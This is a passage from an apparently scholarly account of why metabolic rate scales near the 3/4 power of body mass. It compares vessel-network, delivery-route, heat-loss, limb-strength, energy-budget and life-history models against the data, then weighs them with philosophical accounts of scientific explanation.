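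### A curve that bends the wrong way

Small adjustments to the model might correct its fitted exponent, which is 0.81 instead of about 0.73, but the direction of the curve's bend is harder to fix. As animals get larger, the local slope falls from above 0.9 towards 0.75 in the model but rises from 0.57 to 0.87 in measured mammals. The slopes differ most among the smallest species, where the model's is more than 1.5 times the measured one.

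The curve bends this way because the first term of the two-term equation, which pulls the slope towards 1, matters most in small animals. Reversing the bend would require a smaller share of narrow vessels in small animals or a larger share in large ones.

Savage and colleagues found that the data look most like a network with a = 2 from the heart to the capillaries. In such a network the slope quickly approaches 3/4 from below. One set of artificial animals covering the full range of sizes gave 0.743, and even very small networks did not bring the exponent down to 2/3. But there is strong evidence against this network. Blood has to slow down before it reaches the capillaries to have time to give up its oxygen, and it can slow down only if the total cross-section grows. In the 1997 model, 24 levels with a = 3 widen the total cross-section 256-fold. Measurements of small vessels also give values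 of a near 3. And if a = 2 held throughout, the change from wide to narrow vessels, which the model puts at a radius of about a millimetre, would have to happen in vessels narrower than a capillary, whose radius is a few thousandths of a millimetre.

Kolokotrones and colleagues, who established the bend in the mammal data, tried three modifications to the model. Relaxing the rules for the shape of the wide vessels left the curve bending the wrong way. Placing the transition from wide to narrow vessels a fixed number of levels from the heart, instead of from the capillaries, bent the curve the right way but fitted almost as badly as the original. Placing the transition at a fixed proportion of the levels, so that a deeper network has more of both kinds of vessel, fitted nearly as well as the quadratic curve.

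Kolokotrones and colleagues chose the repair after seeing the curve, and it was the only one of the three that worked. They present it as worth further study and leave open whether it is physically realistic. The original model had a reason for where it placed the change. Capillaries are identical in all animals, so a change at one particular radius is always the same number of levels from them. The repair places the change at a fixed proportion of levels, so it happens at a larger radius in larger animals, and Kolokotrones and colleagues give no calculation showing why it should.

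The repair also changes the predicted exponent. Suppose the first fraction f of the levels, counting from the heart, have a = 2 and the rest have a = 3. Summed over all levels, blood volume in very large animals then grows as N_cap^(1 + f/3), so the exponent approaches 3/(3 + f). This equals 3/4 only if f is 1, which means there are no narrow levels. With f = 1/2 it is about 0.86, which is consistent with the steep slopes among the largest mammals. In the repaired model, supply networks still shape metabolic scaling, but the model no longer derives 3/4.

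### The charge of mathematical error

Before anyone had worked out the finite-size predictions in detail, Kozłowski and Konarzewski (2004) argued in *Is West, Brown and Enquist's model of allometric scaling mathematically correct* that the derivation contradicts itself. To obtain the length rule, the 1997 paper treats the body as a collection of spheres, one for each vessel at a given level, with a diameter equal to the vessel's length. At the lowest level the vessels are capillaries, which have the same length in every species. Their spheres are therefore the same size too, and a body with twice the volume needs twice as many of them. The number of capillaries, and with it the metabolic rate, would then be proportional to body mass, giving an exponent of 1.

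They illustrated this with three imaginary animals, whose vessels split into five at each of 7, 9 or 11 branchings. Adding up the spheres gave body masses of 1.1, 27.6 and 690 milligrams. Blood took up 6 per cent of the smallest body, 18 per cent of the next and 53 per cent of the largest, so in a somewhat larger animal it would take up more than 100 per cent.

Brown, West and Enquist (2005), in *Yes, West, Brown and Enquist's model of allometric scaling*, replied that the critics had misread the assumption. In their model, only the capillary stays the same size, while the tissue it serves grows as the 1/4 power of body mass, which they called a result of the theory. For the same imaginary networks, they set body mass in proportion to blood volume instead of adding up spheres. The second animal then weighs 81.5 milligrams instead of 27.6. It has 25 times as many capillaries as the first and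 about 74 times the mass, which corresponds to an exponent of 3/4.

In their 2005 rejoinder, *West, Brown and Enquist's model of allometric scaling again*, Kozłowski and Konarzewski objected that this calculation assumes the relation it is meant to derive and never checks whether the spheres still add up to the body. They saw three ways to resolve the contradiction: tissue could be denser in larger animals, which is unlikely; the exponent could be 1; or capillary size could differ between species. They favoured the third and cited measurements in which capillaries were longer and wider in larger mammals. Savage and colleagues, however, say that a large amount of data shows no systematic trend in capillary size.

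The critics were right about the 1997 wording, but the contradiction can be removed. The length rule requires only that, within one animal, the volume of tissue a vessel serves is the same multiple of its length cubed at every level. This multiple can differ between a mouse and a horse. Assuming that vessels serve spheres of tissue adds the condition that it be the same in both, but the derivation works without that assumption, as the later version by Savage and colleagues shows.

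Dropping the spheres, though, means that the largest vessels reach a smaller part of the way through a larger body. In the model, the length of the aorta grows as N_cap^(1/3), which is the 1/4 power of body mass, while the length of a body that keeps its shape grows as the 1/3 power. An animal 10,000 times heavier would be about 22 times as long but have an aorta only 10 times as long. This is hard to reconcile with a network that fills the body in the same way at every size.

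Part of the exchange was about which organisms the model describes. The 1997 paper claimed to cover insects' air tubes, plants' sap vessels and vertebrates' lungs. Kozłowski and Konarzewski objected that an insect has a separate set of tubes in each body segment, that plant vessels run side by side and diverge without really splitting, and that reptiles and amphibians have spongy lungs in which no single path leads to a given capillary. Brown and colleagues pointed to their separately published plant model and said that the 1997 paper contained no model for insects. That concession matters for the claim that one mechanism explains quarter powers across all of life.

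Savage and colleagues said in 2008 that the debates about the model had been at cross purposes, because people on both sides took 3/4 as its prediction for real animals. One common complaint, that the model cannot produce any other exponent, does make this mistake. Their point also weakens a common defence, because an observed exponent close to 3/4 does not confirm a model that predicts 0.81.

It describes the 2004–2005 exchange less well. The dispute about spheres does not concern finite size, and Kozłowski and Konarzewski did test the finite-size prediction. Brown and colleagues had written that basal rates follow 3/4 closely, with some deviations in the smallest mammals, as the model predicted. The model predicts steeper slopes for those mammals, but Kozłowski and Konarzewski fitted lines to the small species in data compiled by the model's supporters and found slopes of 0.66 below 250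 grams, 0.64 below 500 grams and 0.66 below a kilogram. They concluded that the mammal data count against the model, and the 2008 analysis confirmed that the model's curve bends the opposite way from the data.

### Measuring real vessels

For most of this argument, researchers had few measurements of the vessels themselves. Savage and colleagues listed data on the coronary arteries of humans, rats and pigs, and on the lungs of armadillos. They asked for measurements of how vessel lengths and radii change at each branching, throughout the body and in more species.

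In *Testing Foundations of Biological Scaling Theory Using Automated Measurements of Vascular Networks*, Newberry, Ennis and Savage (2015) wrote software that reads the length, radius and connections of blood vessels from magnetic resonance scans, and used it to measure thousands of vessels in 20 people. They estimated the scaling exponents in four ways, two from individual branchings and two from properties of the whole network. The radii matched the predicted patterns but the lengths did not, and Newberry and colleagues concluded that the theory may need new principles.

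This result confirms one of the two geometric rules and counts against the other, and the exponent depends on both. If lengths shrink by n^(−s) instead of n^(−1/3), the exponent b becomes 1/(s + 2/a). With a = 2, b is 0.83 when s is 0.2 and 0.67 when s is 0.5. Modest departures from the length rule therefore move the prediction across the whole range that biologists dispute.

Older measurements of radii come mostly from single organs. The preprint *The Dynamic Origin of Kleiber's Law and the Generalized Metabolic Scaling Theorem* (Marchesi, 2026) collects several. The last column below shows the metabolic exponent that b = 3a/(a + 6) would give if an animal's whole network branched the same way.

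| Vessels | Measured a | Implied b |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary arteries, pig | 2.70 ± 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Lung arteries, human | 2.65 | 0.92 |
| Brain arteries, human | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 0.98 |

All three values are closer to 3 than to 2. This is compatible with the 1997 model, which predicts a = 3 in the narrow vessels that make up most branchings in any organ. The brain figure comes from 157 branchings in ten patients and is too uncertain to rule out much. The model's 3/4 exponent depends on a = 2 in the arteries close to the heart, but Marchesi notes that few published data give a separate value for each level in large arteries.

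### Tracing the exponent to the heartbeat

Marchesi argues that 3/4 comes from the physics of pulse waves and cannot come from minimising friction. The preprint presents this as a reversal of the standard account because it wrongly describes West and colleagues as assuming a = 3 throughout, which would give b = 1. Savage and colleagues and Ilker and colleagues both show, in retelling the derivation, that the 1997 model already uses a = 2 in the large vessels, also to prevent reflections. The formula b = 3a/(a + 6), which Marchesi states in a general form for any number of dimensions, does make the role of the waves much easier to see.

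The preprint is also more explicit that matching the pulse gives a = 2 if the pulse travels at the same speed in wide and narrow vessels. If the speed is instead proportional to r^(−1/2), where r is the vessel's radius, a is 5/2 and the metabolic exponent b is 0.88. Which case applies depends on the vessel walls. In a thin elastic tube, the speed of a pulse is proportional to the square root of wall thickness divided by radius. If thickness is proportional to radius, the speed is constant and a is exactly 2. If thickness doesn't change with radius, a is 5/2. For coronary and brain arteries, Marchesi uses measurements in which thickness grows as the 0.77 power of the radius. If the large arteries followed the same rule, and their walls were equally stiff, a would be about 2.1 and b about 0.78. So even the part of the theory that produces 3/4 would give only a nearby value for these arteries,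 and with equally stiff walls it gives exactly 3/4 only if thickness is proportional to radius.

Similarly, Marchesi takes the proportionality of blood volume to body mass from observation, whereas the 1997 paper claimed to derive it. Blood makes up about 7 per cent of a mammal's mass, and this share varies by less than 15 per cent between species. Marchesi estimates that a slight trend in this share with body size, within that margin, could shift b by up to 0.05, more than half the difference between 2/3 and 3/4.

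The main new prediction is that the exponent should rise from 3/4 to about 0.88 or more below a critical body mass, where pulse waves stop mattering. This mass depends on the Womersley number, which compares the inertia of a pulsing fluid with its viscosity. The number is the vessel's radius times the square root of the ratio of pulse frequency to kinematic viscosity (viscosity divided by density), and is about 19 in the human aorta. Marchesi argues that it rises as the 1/4 power of body mass and takes 2 as the value below which viscosity dominates. This gives a critical mass of 8.7 grams, about that of a shrew. A threshold of 1.5 or 2.5 gives 2.8 or 21 grams instead.

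Marchesi says this agrees with exponents of 0.87 to 0.95 reported for small mammals. The large data sets on mammals show the reverse, with a local slope of about 0.60 at 10 grams. The predicted exponent is therefore too high for small mammals, as it is in the finite-size version of the 1997 model.

The Womersley number gives some support to the repair that moves the change between vessel types. If the change happens at a fixed value of this number, a slower heartbeat shifts it to wider vessels. Heart rate falls as about the 1/4 power of mass, so in an animal 10,000 times heavier the change would happen at about three times the radius. That is about five levels further from the capillaries, in a network with about ten more levels. The change would therefore move with body size, unlike in the original model, although it would not stay at a strictly fixed proportion of the network's levels.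 This argument makes such a shift physically reasonable, but it does not show that the resulting curve would match the mammal data.

Marchesi also derives that the exponent for networks of this kind in three dimensions should lie between 3/4 and 1, with the pulse setting the lower limit. Birds have a strong heartbeat and a branching circulation, and the preprint predicts that almost all of them follow 3/4, but their measured exponent is about 0.66. The exponent for small mammals, analyzed separately, is also below 3/4.

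In a flat body the same argument gives 2/3, and Marchesi proposes flatworms as a test. The exponent near 3/4 in the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* already counts against the prediction, but flatworms have no blood vessels, so they are a weak test of a theory about pulses. The early chick embryo would be a fairer test, because it has a beating heart and a nearly flat network of vessels. If the argument is right, its exponent should start near 2/3 and move towards 3/4 as the network grows into three dimensions.

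## Other derivations of the same exponent

The vessel-network model derives the 3/4 exponent from branching arteries, a pulse and identical capillaries. Other theorists have derived the same exponent, or a range that includes it, from the distance oxygen has to travel, heat loss, limb strength, the size of fat stores, or the way natural selection divides energy between growth and offspring. A measured exponent close to 3/4 is therefore weak evidence for any one of these models.

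### Delivery without fractal branching

In 1999 Jayanth Banavar, Amos Maritan and Andrea Rinaldo derived the exponent 3/4 without specifying how vessels branch. In Ilker and colleagues' account of the argument, the body is a collection of sites that all use oxygen at the same rate, and links carry blood to them from a single source. The volume of blood in a link is assumed to be proportional to the flow through it. The total volume is then smallest when the links form a tree without loops, and a site k links from the source accounts for k units of blood. If the farthest sites are h links away and the sites fill a three-dimensional body, the number of sites grows as h³ and their average distance from the source grows as h, so blood volume grows as h⁴. Metabolic rate is proportional to the number of sites and body mass to blood volume, so b = 3/4.

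Ilker and colleagues point out that the derivation implicitly assumes blood crosses every link in the same time. The volume of blood in a link equals the flow multiplied by the crossing time, so volume is proportional to flow only if that time is constant. Links are longer in larger animals, in proportion to M^(1/12), so blood speed must increase by the same factor.

Banavar, Moses and colleagues (2010), in *A general basis for quarter-power scaling in animals*, made the speed of the blood explicit. James Brown, who helped to create the vessel-network model, was one of the team. They divided the body into units of tissue that each use oxygen at a fixed rate, so the number of units is proportional to the metabolic rate, R. Each unit has its own straight route from the heart, with an average length proportional to M^(1/3). If u is the speed of the blood, the oxygen in transit is proportional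 to R·M^(1/3)/u. It must also be proportional to body mass, because it has to fit inside the animal. Therefore

R ∝ M^(2/3)·u.

If blood flows at the same speed in all animals, b is 2/3. A higher speed in larger animals raises b, but only up to a limit. Each unit of tissue receives oxygen at a fixed rate, so faster blood means wider gaps between the particles on a route, and a gap cannot be longer than the shortest route. That route is about as long as one unit is wide, and the width is proportional to (M/R)^(1/3). At the maximum speed, b is 3/4 and speed grows as M^(1/12), so blood in an animal 10,000 times heavier would flow about 2.2 times as fast.

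A branching version of the network gives the same exponents. In it, the aorta grows in step with the body, as the 1/3 power of mass. In the 1997 model it grew as the 1/4 power, which was a weakness. But the branching version has to assume that blood moves at one speed throughout an animal, although Banavar and colleagues acknowledge that it slows by several orders of magnitude before it enters the capillaries.

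Dodds (2009), in *On the optimal form of branching supply and collection networks*, started from nearly the same geometry and concluded that b is 2/3. Dodds looked for the network with the smallest volume, which runs as directly as possible from the heart to each capillary, and assumed that blood speed in resting animals changes little with body size. The two derivations therefore differ mainly over blood speed, which can be measured. Dodds cites evidence that speeds in the aorta and the capillaries hardly vary. Banavar and colleagues cite evidence that speed grows as M^(1/12), and add that it must, because circulation times grow as M^(1/4) over distances that grow as M^(1/3).

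They also disagree about what evolution favours, and neither view follows from the geometry. Banavar and colleagues expect natural selection to maximise metabolic power and so push animals up to the 3/4 limit. Dodds argues that a resting animal does better with a lower metabolic rate, so an exponent above 2/3 would point to some additional limit or disadvantage.

Dodds tested the geometry on river networks, which collect fluid instead of distributing it as arteries do. A river basin is a surface, so the volume of water in the network should grow as the 3/2 power of the basin's area. Data for the Mississippi, the Amazon, the Congo and the Nile fit this prediction over six orders of magnitude in area. The result supports the volume calculation but not the assumption about blood speed.

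All these models imply that larger animals have fewer capillaries in use per gram. However, Agutter and Wheatley (2004), in *Metabolic scaling*, report that the density of capillaries is roughly constant among mammals larger than a rat. Dodds answers that only the active capillaries count, since many are inactive at rest. This keeps the models consistent with the reported densities but weakens the explanation, because an animal with spare capillaries could deliver more oxygen than it does. Glazier makes the related objection that exercise remodels an animal's blood vessels, which suggests that supply adjusts to demand and not the other way round.

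### Heat loss and the strength of limbs

The surface law of 1838 ignored insulation and tolerance of cold. Ilker and colleagues describe a modern version. At the lowest air temperature an animal can stand without raising its metabolism, its resting rate equals its heat loss:

R = H·A·ΔT,

where A is the surface area, ΔT is the difference between the temperature of the body surface and that of the air, and H measures how easily heat passes between them. If H and ΔT were the same in all animals, b would be 2/3. But larger mammals tolerate colder air, down to about −30 °C for a resting polar bear, and ΔT grows roughly as M^0.2. That alone would raise b to 0.87. Thicker fur lowers H in larger mammals, at least up to about 10 kilograms, and if H fell as M^(−0.12), b would be 3/4.

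Nobody knows precisely how H varies with mass, so the equation is consistent with an exponent of 3/4 but does not predict it. Causation could also be reversed, with animals growing the coat that suits their metabolic rate, as Hoesslin's cold dog did. Agutter and Wheatley add that heat loss is an unlikely explanation for cold-blooded animals and microbes, which do not keep a constant body temperature.

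Surfaces can also limit what an organism takes in. Patterson calculated in 1992 how quickly dissolved substances reach small aquatic organisms through the layer of water around them. Depending on the organism's shape and the flow of the water, the exponent ranged from 0.31 to 1.25, close to the measured range of about 0.3 to 1.2. Agutter and Wheatley consider the model neglected but note that it leaves out active uptake, which probably dominates in many organisms. It is also hard to extend to land animals.

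The engineer Thomas McMahon derived exactly 3/4 in 1973 from the way columns buckle. A column becomes unstable beyond a length proportional to the 2/3 power of its diameter, d. If animals' limbs keep the same margin of safety at every size, their mass, M, is proportional to d²·d^(2/3), or d^(8/3), so d grows as M^(3/8). The cross-section of a muscle, d², then grows as M^(3/4), and so does the muscle's power if the force per unit area and the speed of contraction do not depend on body size.

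The argument is about muscles rather than blood vessels or heat, and muscles do little work in a resting animal. It should therefore apply best during hard exercise, but the exponent measured then is about 0.88.

### Adding up processes

Perhaps the 3/4 exponent comes from adding up processes that each have a different exponent. If some of the processes that make up an animal's metabolic rate grow with surface area and others with mass, the total will grow at a rate in between. Economos proposed a sum of this kind, with one term for surface area and another for the work of holding the body up against gravity. Ballesteros and colleagues revived the two-term form in 2018, with one term for useful work throughout the body and another for heat lost through its surface.

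Take an invented example in which R is in watts and M in kilograms:

R = 3·M^(2/3) + M.

The table compares this total with the single power law that fits the five values best on logarithmic axes, 4.46·M^0.759.

| Body mass | Surface term (W) | Mass term (W) | Total (W) | Fitted power law (W) | Local slope of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 0.139 | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.135 | 0.69 |
| 100 g | 0.646 | 0.100 | 0.746 | 0.776 | 0.71 |
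| 1 kg | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.46 | 0.75 |
| 10 kg | 13.9 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 25.6 | 0.81 |
| 100 kg | 64.6 | 100 | 165 | 147 | 0.87 |

Over a 10,000-fold range of mass, the fitted line explains 99.9 per cent of the variation in the logarithms and stays within about 12 per cent of the total. Yet nothing in the animal scales with an exponent of 0.76. The surface term's share of the total falls from 93 per cent at 10 grams to 39 per cent at 100 kilograms.

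Accurate data would show the slope increasing with mass, as it does in real mammals, but that would not be enough to identify the terms either. The formula 2·M^0.6 + 2·M^0.9 gives totals within 6 per cent of those in the table at all five masses. Yet a one-kilogram animal spends a quarter of its energy on processes proportional to mass in the table's budget and none in the formula's. Metabolic rates vary so much among species of the same mass that whole-animal measurements are unlikely to distinguish the two budgets.

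The alternative is to measure the metabolic rate of each organ. According to Ilker and colleagues, a few organs, including the heart, kidneys, brain and liver, make up about 8 per cent of a person's mass and account for about 72 per cent of the basal metabolic rate. In rats the figures are 14 and 39 per cent. Across mammals, the metabolic rate of the whole liver scales with an exponent of 0.63 to 0.69, that of the brain with 0.67 to 0.71 and that of the kidneys with 0.73 to 0.77. This is good evidence that organs scale differently, but the figures are rough because many come from tissue slices, which often underestimate the rate in a living organ.

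Charles Darveau and colleagues took the idea furthest in 2002 with the allometric cascade, which the critique *Red Herrings and Rotten Fish* quotes as a "multiple-causes model". Their version for mammals added up ten processes, such as protein turnover, the pumping of sodium and potassium across cell membranes, and the work of the heart. Each had its own prefactor and exponent, giving twenty parameters, many of them hard to measure. The exponents are also inputs to the model, so even if they were all correct, it would not explain why protein turnover, for example, scales as it does.

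The two-term budget has a similar gap. Ilker and colleagues object that the measured metabolic rate is all heat, so it cannot be split into useful work and heat lost at the surface. Heat that leaves through the surface also doesn't have to grow in proportion to the surface.

Dynamic energy budget theory, which the Dutch biologist Bas Kooijman developed, splits the body's mass instead. One part is structure, M_s, which needs energy for its upkeep, so R is proportional to M_s. The other is reserves, M_r, such as fat. Enzymes release energy from the reserves only at the surfaces of the stores, and the theory assumes that an individual store grows in proportion to structure. Larger stores have less surface per gram, so R is also proportional to M_r/M_s^(1/3). Both statements can hold only if M_r grows as M_s^(4/3). Adding the two masses gives

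M = k₁·R + k₂·R^(4/3),

where k₁ and k₂ are constants. The finite-size version of the vessel-network model has the same form, although one theory is about fat stores and the other about arteries. Both curves therefore bend the wrong way for mammals.

Measurements inside the animal can distinguish these derivations. In the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea*, larger worms hold proportionally more reserves, but the theory predicts this only for comparisons between species. Within a species, it predicts that reserves grow in proportion to structure, whereas in the worms they grow roughly as the 1.6 power of structure.

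### Limits that shift with activity

Glazier treats 2/3 and 1 as limits between which exponents can vary. In a body that keeps its shape, exchange through the surface grows as M^(2/3), while the demand of tissue throughout the body grows as M. Where an animal falls between the two depends on its metabolic level, meaning how intensely it uses energy for its size. A torpid animal uses so little energy that its surface imposes no limit, so its exponent should be close to 1. A warm animal at rest has to replace the heat it loses, which lowers the exponent towards 2/3. During maximum effort, the muscles set the demand and the exponent rises towards 1 again. Dodds adds that animals can sustain such effort only briefly, because it draws on stored energy.

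This fits the finding that mammals have a higher exponent during hard exercise than in the cold. They are working at their limit in both cases, but in the cold the demand comes from heat loss through the skin. A theory in which a fixed network of vessels sets the exponent does not obviously explain the difference. Birds may be an exception to Glazier's pattern, since Agutter and Wheatley mention reports that birds' exponent falls as their energy use rises.

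The amphipods that live with predatory fish also support the account's claim that demand usually shapes supply. Their exponents for growth rate and gill area are lower too, and close to their metabolic exponent. Glazier proposes that fish hunt selectively by size, which changes how the amphipods' growth varies with size, and that metabolism and gill area change in response. It is hard to see how fish could act on the gills directly. *Effects of Fish Predators on the Mass-Related Energetics*, a study of such populations, found only limited support for either the 2/3 or the 3/4 model.

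The account's weakness is that many factors can change the exponent, including temperature, acidity, diet and captivity. It predicts the direction of a change in the exponent better than the exponent's value. Glazier also suggests that if exponents vary between two boundaries, many will fall in the middle, so a cluster around 3/4 would not need a separate mechanism to explain it.

### An exponent that selection chooses

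Craig White and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the exponent is what natural selection favours for growing and reproducing, not the result of a physical limit. In their model, which Ilker and colleagues present in simplified form, a young animal grows at the rate g·M^b, where g is a constant. After reaching maturity it also spends r·M^γ on reproduction, so its growth slows to

g·M^b − r·M^γ.

The exponent γ is normally larger than b, so the energy used for reproduction catches up with the energy available and growth stops. The animal also faces a constant risk of death. White and colleagues calculated its lifetime reproduction by adding up the energy it puts into reproduction at each age, weighted by its chance of still being alive. With the other parameters fixed, one value of b gives the highest total.

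The best exponent was close to 3/4 for their chosen parameters, some of which they took from measurements and others, such as the maximum life span, they guessed. When they varied the parameters over ranges they considered plausible, the best exponent was usually below 1. In *Mathematical model of animal growth* (2022), a press release from Monash University, White says that scaling therefore need not result from physical or geometric limits.

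The result depends on how well the model describes growth. In *Comment on Metabolic scaling is the product of life-history optimization*, Kearney and Jusup (2023) argued that the model cannot reproduce the combinations of growth and reproduction seen in some animals, including domestic chickens, and that realistic parameters might substantially change its conclusions. Froese and Pauly objected that fish start to reproduce before their growth slows, so reproduction cannot cause the slowdown. In *Response to Comments on Metabolic scaling is the product of life-history optimization*, White, Alton and colleagues (2023) accepted that the model is incomplete for some species and proposed tests to distinguish optimality theories from constraint theories. Ilker and colleagues added that other plausible parameter ranges might not favour an exponent below 1.

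In *Coevolution of body size and metabolic rate in vertebrates*, Kozłowski and his colleagues argue that the risk of death in the wild shapes how each species divides its resources between growth, reproduction and upkeep. The slope of the line through many species is then a by-product of their separate life histories, so selection affects it only indirectly. On this account, a universal exponent is unlikely. *Macroevolution of Steep Interspecific Metabolic Allometry in an Old Insect Order*, a study of dragonflies and damselflies, found that different branches of the group seem to be evolving towards different relations between metabolic rate and mass.

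### Predictions that separate the rivals

West and colleagues extended their theory to growth and found that the growth of many species follows a single curve after rescaling for size and time. Ilker and colleagues repeated the rescaling with exponents of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, and the data fell close to a single curve each time. The match is therefore evidence for an exponent below 1, but not for 3/4 specifically. *A Nonlinear Dynamical View of Kleiber's Law* (Camacho-Vidales and Robledo, 2023) derives 3/4 for plants and animals from statistical mechanics. It doesn't model a particular organ or process, so there is little to check beyond the exponent itself.

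The bend in the mammal data is more useful. It favours the two-term budget, but the slope among the smallest mammals is below 2/3, which a sum of M^(2/3) and M can never produce. The slope among large mammals is above the 3/4 limit of Banavar and colleagues, although they allow for steeper slopes where blood volume can grow faster than body mass, as it might over a narrow range of sizes.

Body shape gives a sharper test, because surface theories and network theories make opposite predictions. If an animal becomes more elongated as it grows, with length proportional to M^(1/2) and width and height to M^(1/4), its surface area grows as M^(3/4), so an exponent set by the surface would rise from 2/3 to 3/4. In Dodds's network, the longer routes need more blood, and the exponent would fall to 1/2. Researchers have measured invertebrates that change shape as they grow, and Glazier lists body shape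 among the influences on the exponent that network theories cannot explain. Most network theories describe animals with closed circulations, however, so the test is weaker evidence against them as accounts of mammals than as universal accounts.

Other tests are unresolved or have not been done. Dodds cites evidence for one assumption about blood speed, and Banavar and colleagues cite evidence for another. Measurements in resting animals of very different sizes could decide between them. Economos's budget implies that the exponent should change in weightlessness, where the gravity term disappears, but Agutter and Wheatley knew of no results from astronauts that tested this.

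Ilker and colleagues conclude that nobody has conclusively validated any of these theories, and that only some of them make testable predictions. Part of the difficulty is that measurements of organs, cells and metabolic rate often come from different species. They recommend taking all these measurements in one organism, and suggest flatworms. Researchers have already measured flatworms' metabolic rate, energy stores and the branching gut that distributes food. The gut measurements cover a thousandfold range of body mass.

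## What separates an explanation from a fitted curve

Models based on blood vessels, buckling limbs or natural selection on growth can each yield an exponent of 3/4 or close to it. A derivation can therefore reach the right number from premises unrelated to the real cause. Philosophers of science disagree about what else an explanation needs, and so about whether the 3/4 exponent has been explained.

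### Derivation from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as a deductive argument. The premises state general laws and, usually, some particular conditions, and the conclusion describes the thing to be explained. At least one general law must be necessary for the deduction, and the premises must be true and testable by observation. The same pattern covers regularities. For example, Galileo's law of free fall near the ground follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation together with the mass and radius of the earth.

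Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation's premises to be true because even strong evidence can be overturned. On their view, if later findings refute a premise, the argument was never an explanation, however good it once looked.

By this standard, the vessel-network model would explain a 3/4 exponent if its assumptions were true and entailed 3/4. It uses general laws of flow and of pulses in elastic tubes. But for animals of realistic size, its assumptions entail a curve whose best-fit line has a slope of 0.81, and measured human vessels do not follow its rule for vessel length. Hempel and Oppenheim also limited their analysis to laws without exceptions, while Kleiber's law is an average over species that scatter widely around it.

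Hempel and Oppenheim also saw that a valid derivation can fail to explain its conclusion. We can deduce Kepler's laws of planetary motion from a combination of those laws and Boyle's law of gases, but this doesn't explain them, because they were among the premises. Deducing them from Newton's laws is a real explanation. They could find no general criterion to separate the two cases and left the problem open.

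The circularity can be harder to spot with exponents. The model of straight delivery routes gives an exponent of 3/4 if blood speed grows as M^(1/12), so assuming that growth without deriving it would amount to assuming the answer. Banavar and colleagues derive it from a limit on how fast blood can usefully flow, but whether resting animals reach that limit is disputed.

### Causes that someone could change

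Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know the outcome. The philosopher James Woodward thought that a deduction must also show what would have changed the outcome in order to explain it. *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation* (Saatsi and Pexton, 2013) takes an example from his 2003 book: all ravens are black, this bird is a raven, and therefore it is black. The deduction is valid, but it doesn't show what would have made the bird another colour.

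Woodward contrasts the raven with the electric field around a long, evenly charged wire. Physicists derive the field by adding up the contributions of tiny pieces of charge. The same calculation gives a different field for a bent wire or an uneven charge, so it shows what the field depends on. Woodward (1997) considers such a derivation an explanation because it lets us answer "what if things had been different" questions.

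The relevant changes are interventions, which Hitchcock and Woodward describe as idealised controlled experiments in which the experimenter's action affects the outcome only through the factor under study. According to Woodward (2000), nobody has to be able to carry out the intervention, but the proposed relation has to describe correctly what would happen if someone did. A generalisation can then explain without being a law, as long as it continues to hold under interventions. Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, asks why some philosophers accept Galileo's law of free fall as a law but not quarter-power scaling. For Woodward, the answer would matter less than whether the scaling relation holds under interventions.

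Interventions also show which way an explanation runs. A pendulum's length and the strength of gravity determine its period. The same equation can be rearranged to calculate the length from the period, but the period does not explain the length. Shortening the string changes the period, but changing the period by moving the pendulum to the moon does not change the string's length. Similarly, the 1997 model makes metabolic rate proportional to the number of capillaries, and that equation can also be rearranged. If animals grow more capillaries because their tissues need more oxygen, as Glazier argues from the effects of exercise, then the vessels do not explain the metabolic rate.

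On Woodward's account, a derivation explains the metabolic exponent of 3/4 if it correctly shows how the exponent would differ under other conditions. The vessel-network model predicts such differences with the formula b = 3a/(a + 6), where b is the metabolic exponent and a describes how vessels narrow at each branching. Changing a from 2 to 3 moves b from 3/4 to 1. Saatsi and Pexton prefer the example of changing the number of body dimensions, d. The model gives b = d/(d + 1), so flat organisms, with d = 2, would have an exponent of 2/3.

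They consider this explanatory even though nobody could intervene on the number of dimensions. They conclude that answering what-if questions is enough to explain a regularity, whether or not the answers describe causes. They present the model only as a potential explanation, because not all biologists accept it. The answers also have to be correct. Their example of a nearly flat organism is the flatworm, and the measured exponent for the flatworm *Schmidtea mediterranea* is close to 3/4.

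### Mechanisms with working parts

The philosopher Carl Craver sets a stricter standard in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). He holds that explaining what a system does means describing its parts, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour of the whole. A part belongs to the mechanism if changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and vice versa. A model of how a system could work becomes an explanation only when evidence shows that the system does work that way.

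One of Craver's examples is close to curve fitting. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that reproduce the nerve impulse very accurately. Some of the equations come from the physics of electric currents. Others describe how easily ions cross the cell membrane, and Hodgkin and Huxley chose the form of these to fit their measurements. They warned that the good fit was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. Craver argues that the equations did not explain the impulse by themselves, because they left out how the membrane lets ions through.

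Explaining the 3/4 exponent by this standard requires evidence about real vessels. Unlike a fitted line, the vessel-network model describes parts and what they do. But measurements in people support its rule for radii and contradict its rule for lengths, and Glazier points out that nobody has directly shown that a difference in network geometry changes the metabolic scaling of whole animals. The formula b = d/(d + 1) would not meet Craver's standard either, because it does not identify the part of the body that sets the rate.

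### Details that do not matter

Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that some models explain a pattern because we can show that many different systems behave alike on a large scale, since the details that distinguish them are irrelevant to that behavior. On this view, the models' explanatory power doesn't come from features they share with real systems. Water and air, for example, consist of different molecules, but the same equations describe how both flow.

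In the vessel derivation, the exponent does not depend on the number of branches at each split, because that number cancels out. West and Brown point to a broader result by Banavar, Maritan and Rinaldo, who obtained 3/4 for networks that need not branch hierarchically. Their model also gives d/(d + 1) in d dimensions. The 4 in quarter powers would then come from the three dimensions of space, as d + 1, and the branching pattern would not affect the exponent.

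But in these models the exponent does depend on other details, including how vessels narrow, how fast blood flows and how large the animal is. A minimal-model explanation would have to show that such differences have no effect among real animals, which is hard to reconcile with different exponents for birds and mammals, or for rest and exercise. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, also argues that the proposal cannot say why the model explains its target and not the reverse, and that it may reduce to the ordinary view that a model explains through features it shares with its target. The network models seem to support his last point, because they can explain metabolic scaling only if animals, like the models, have a supply network that limits metabolic rate.

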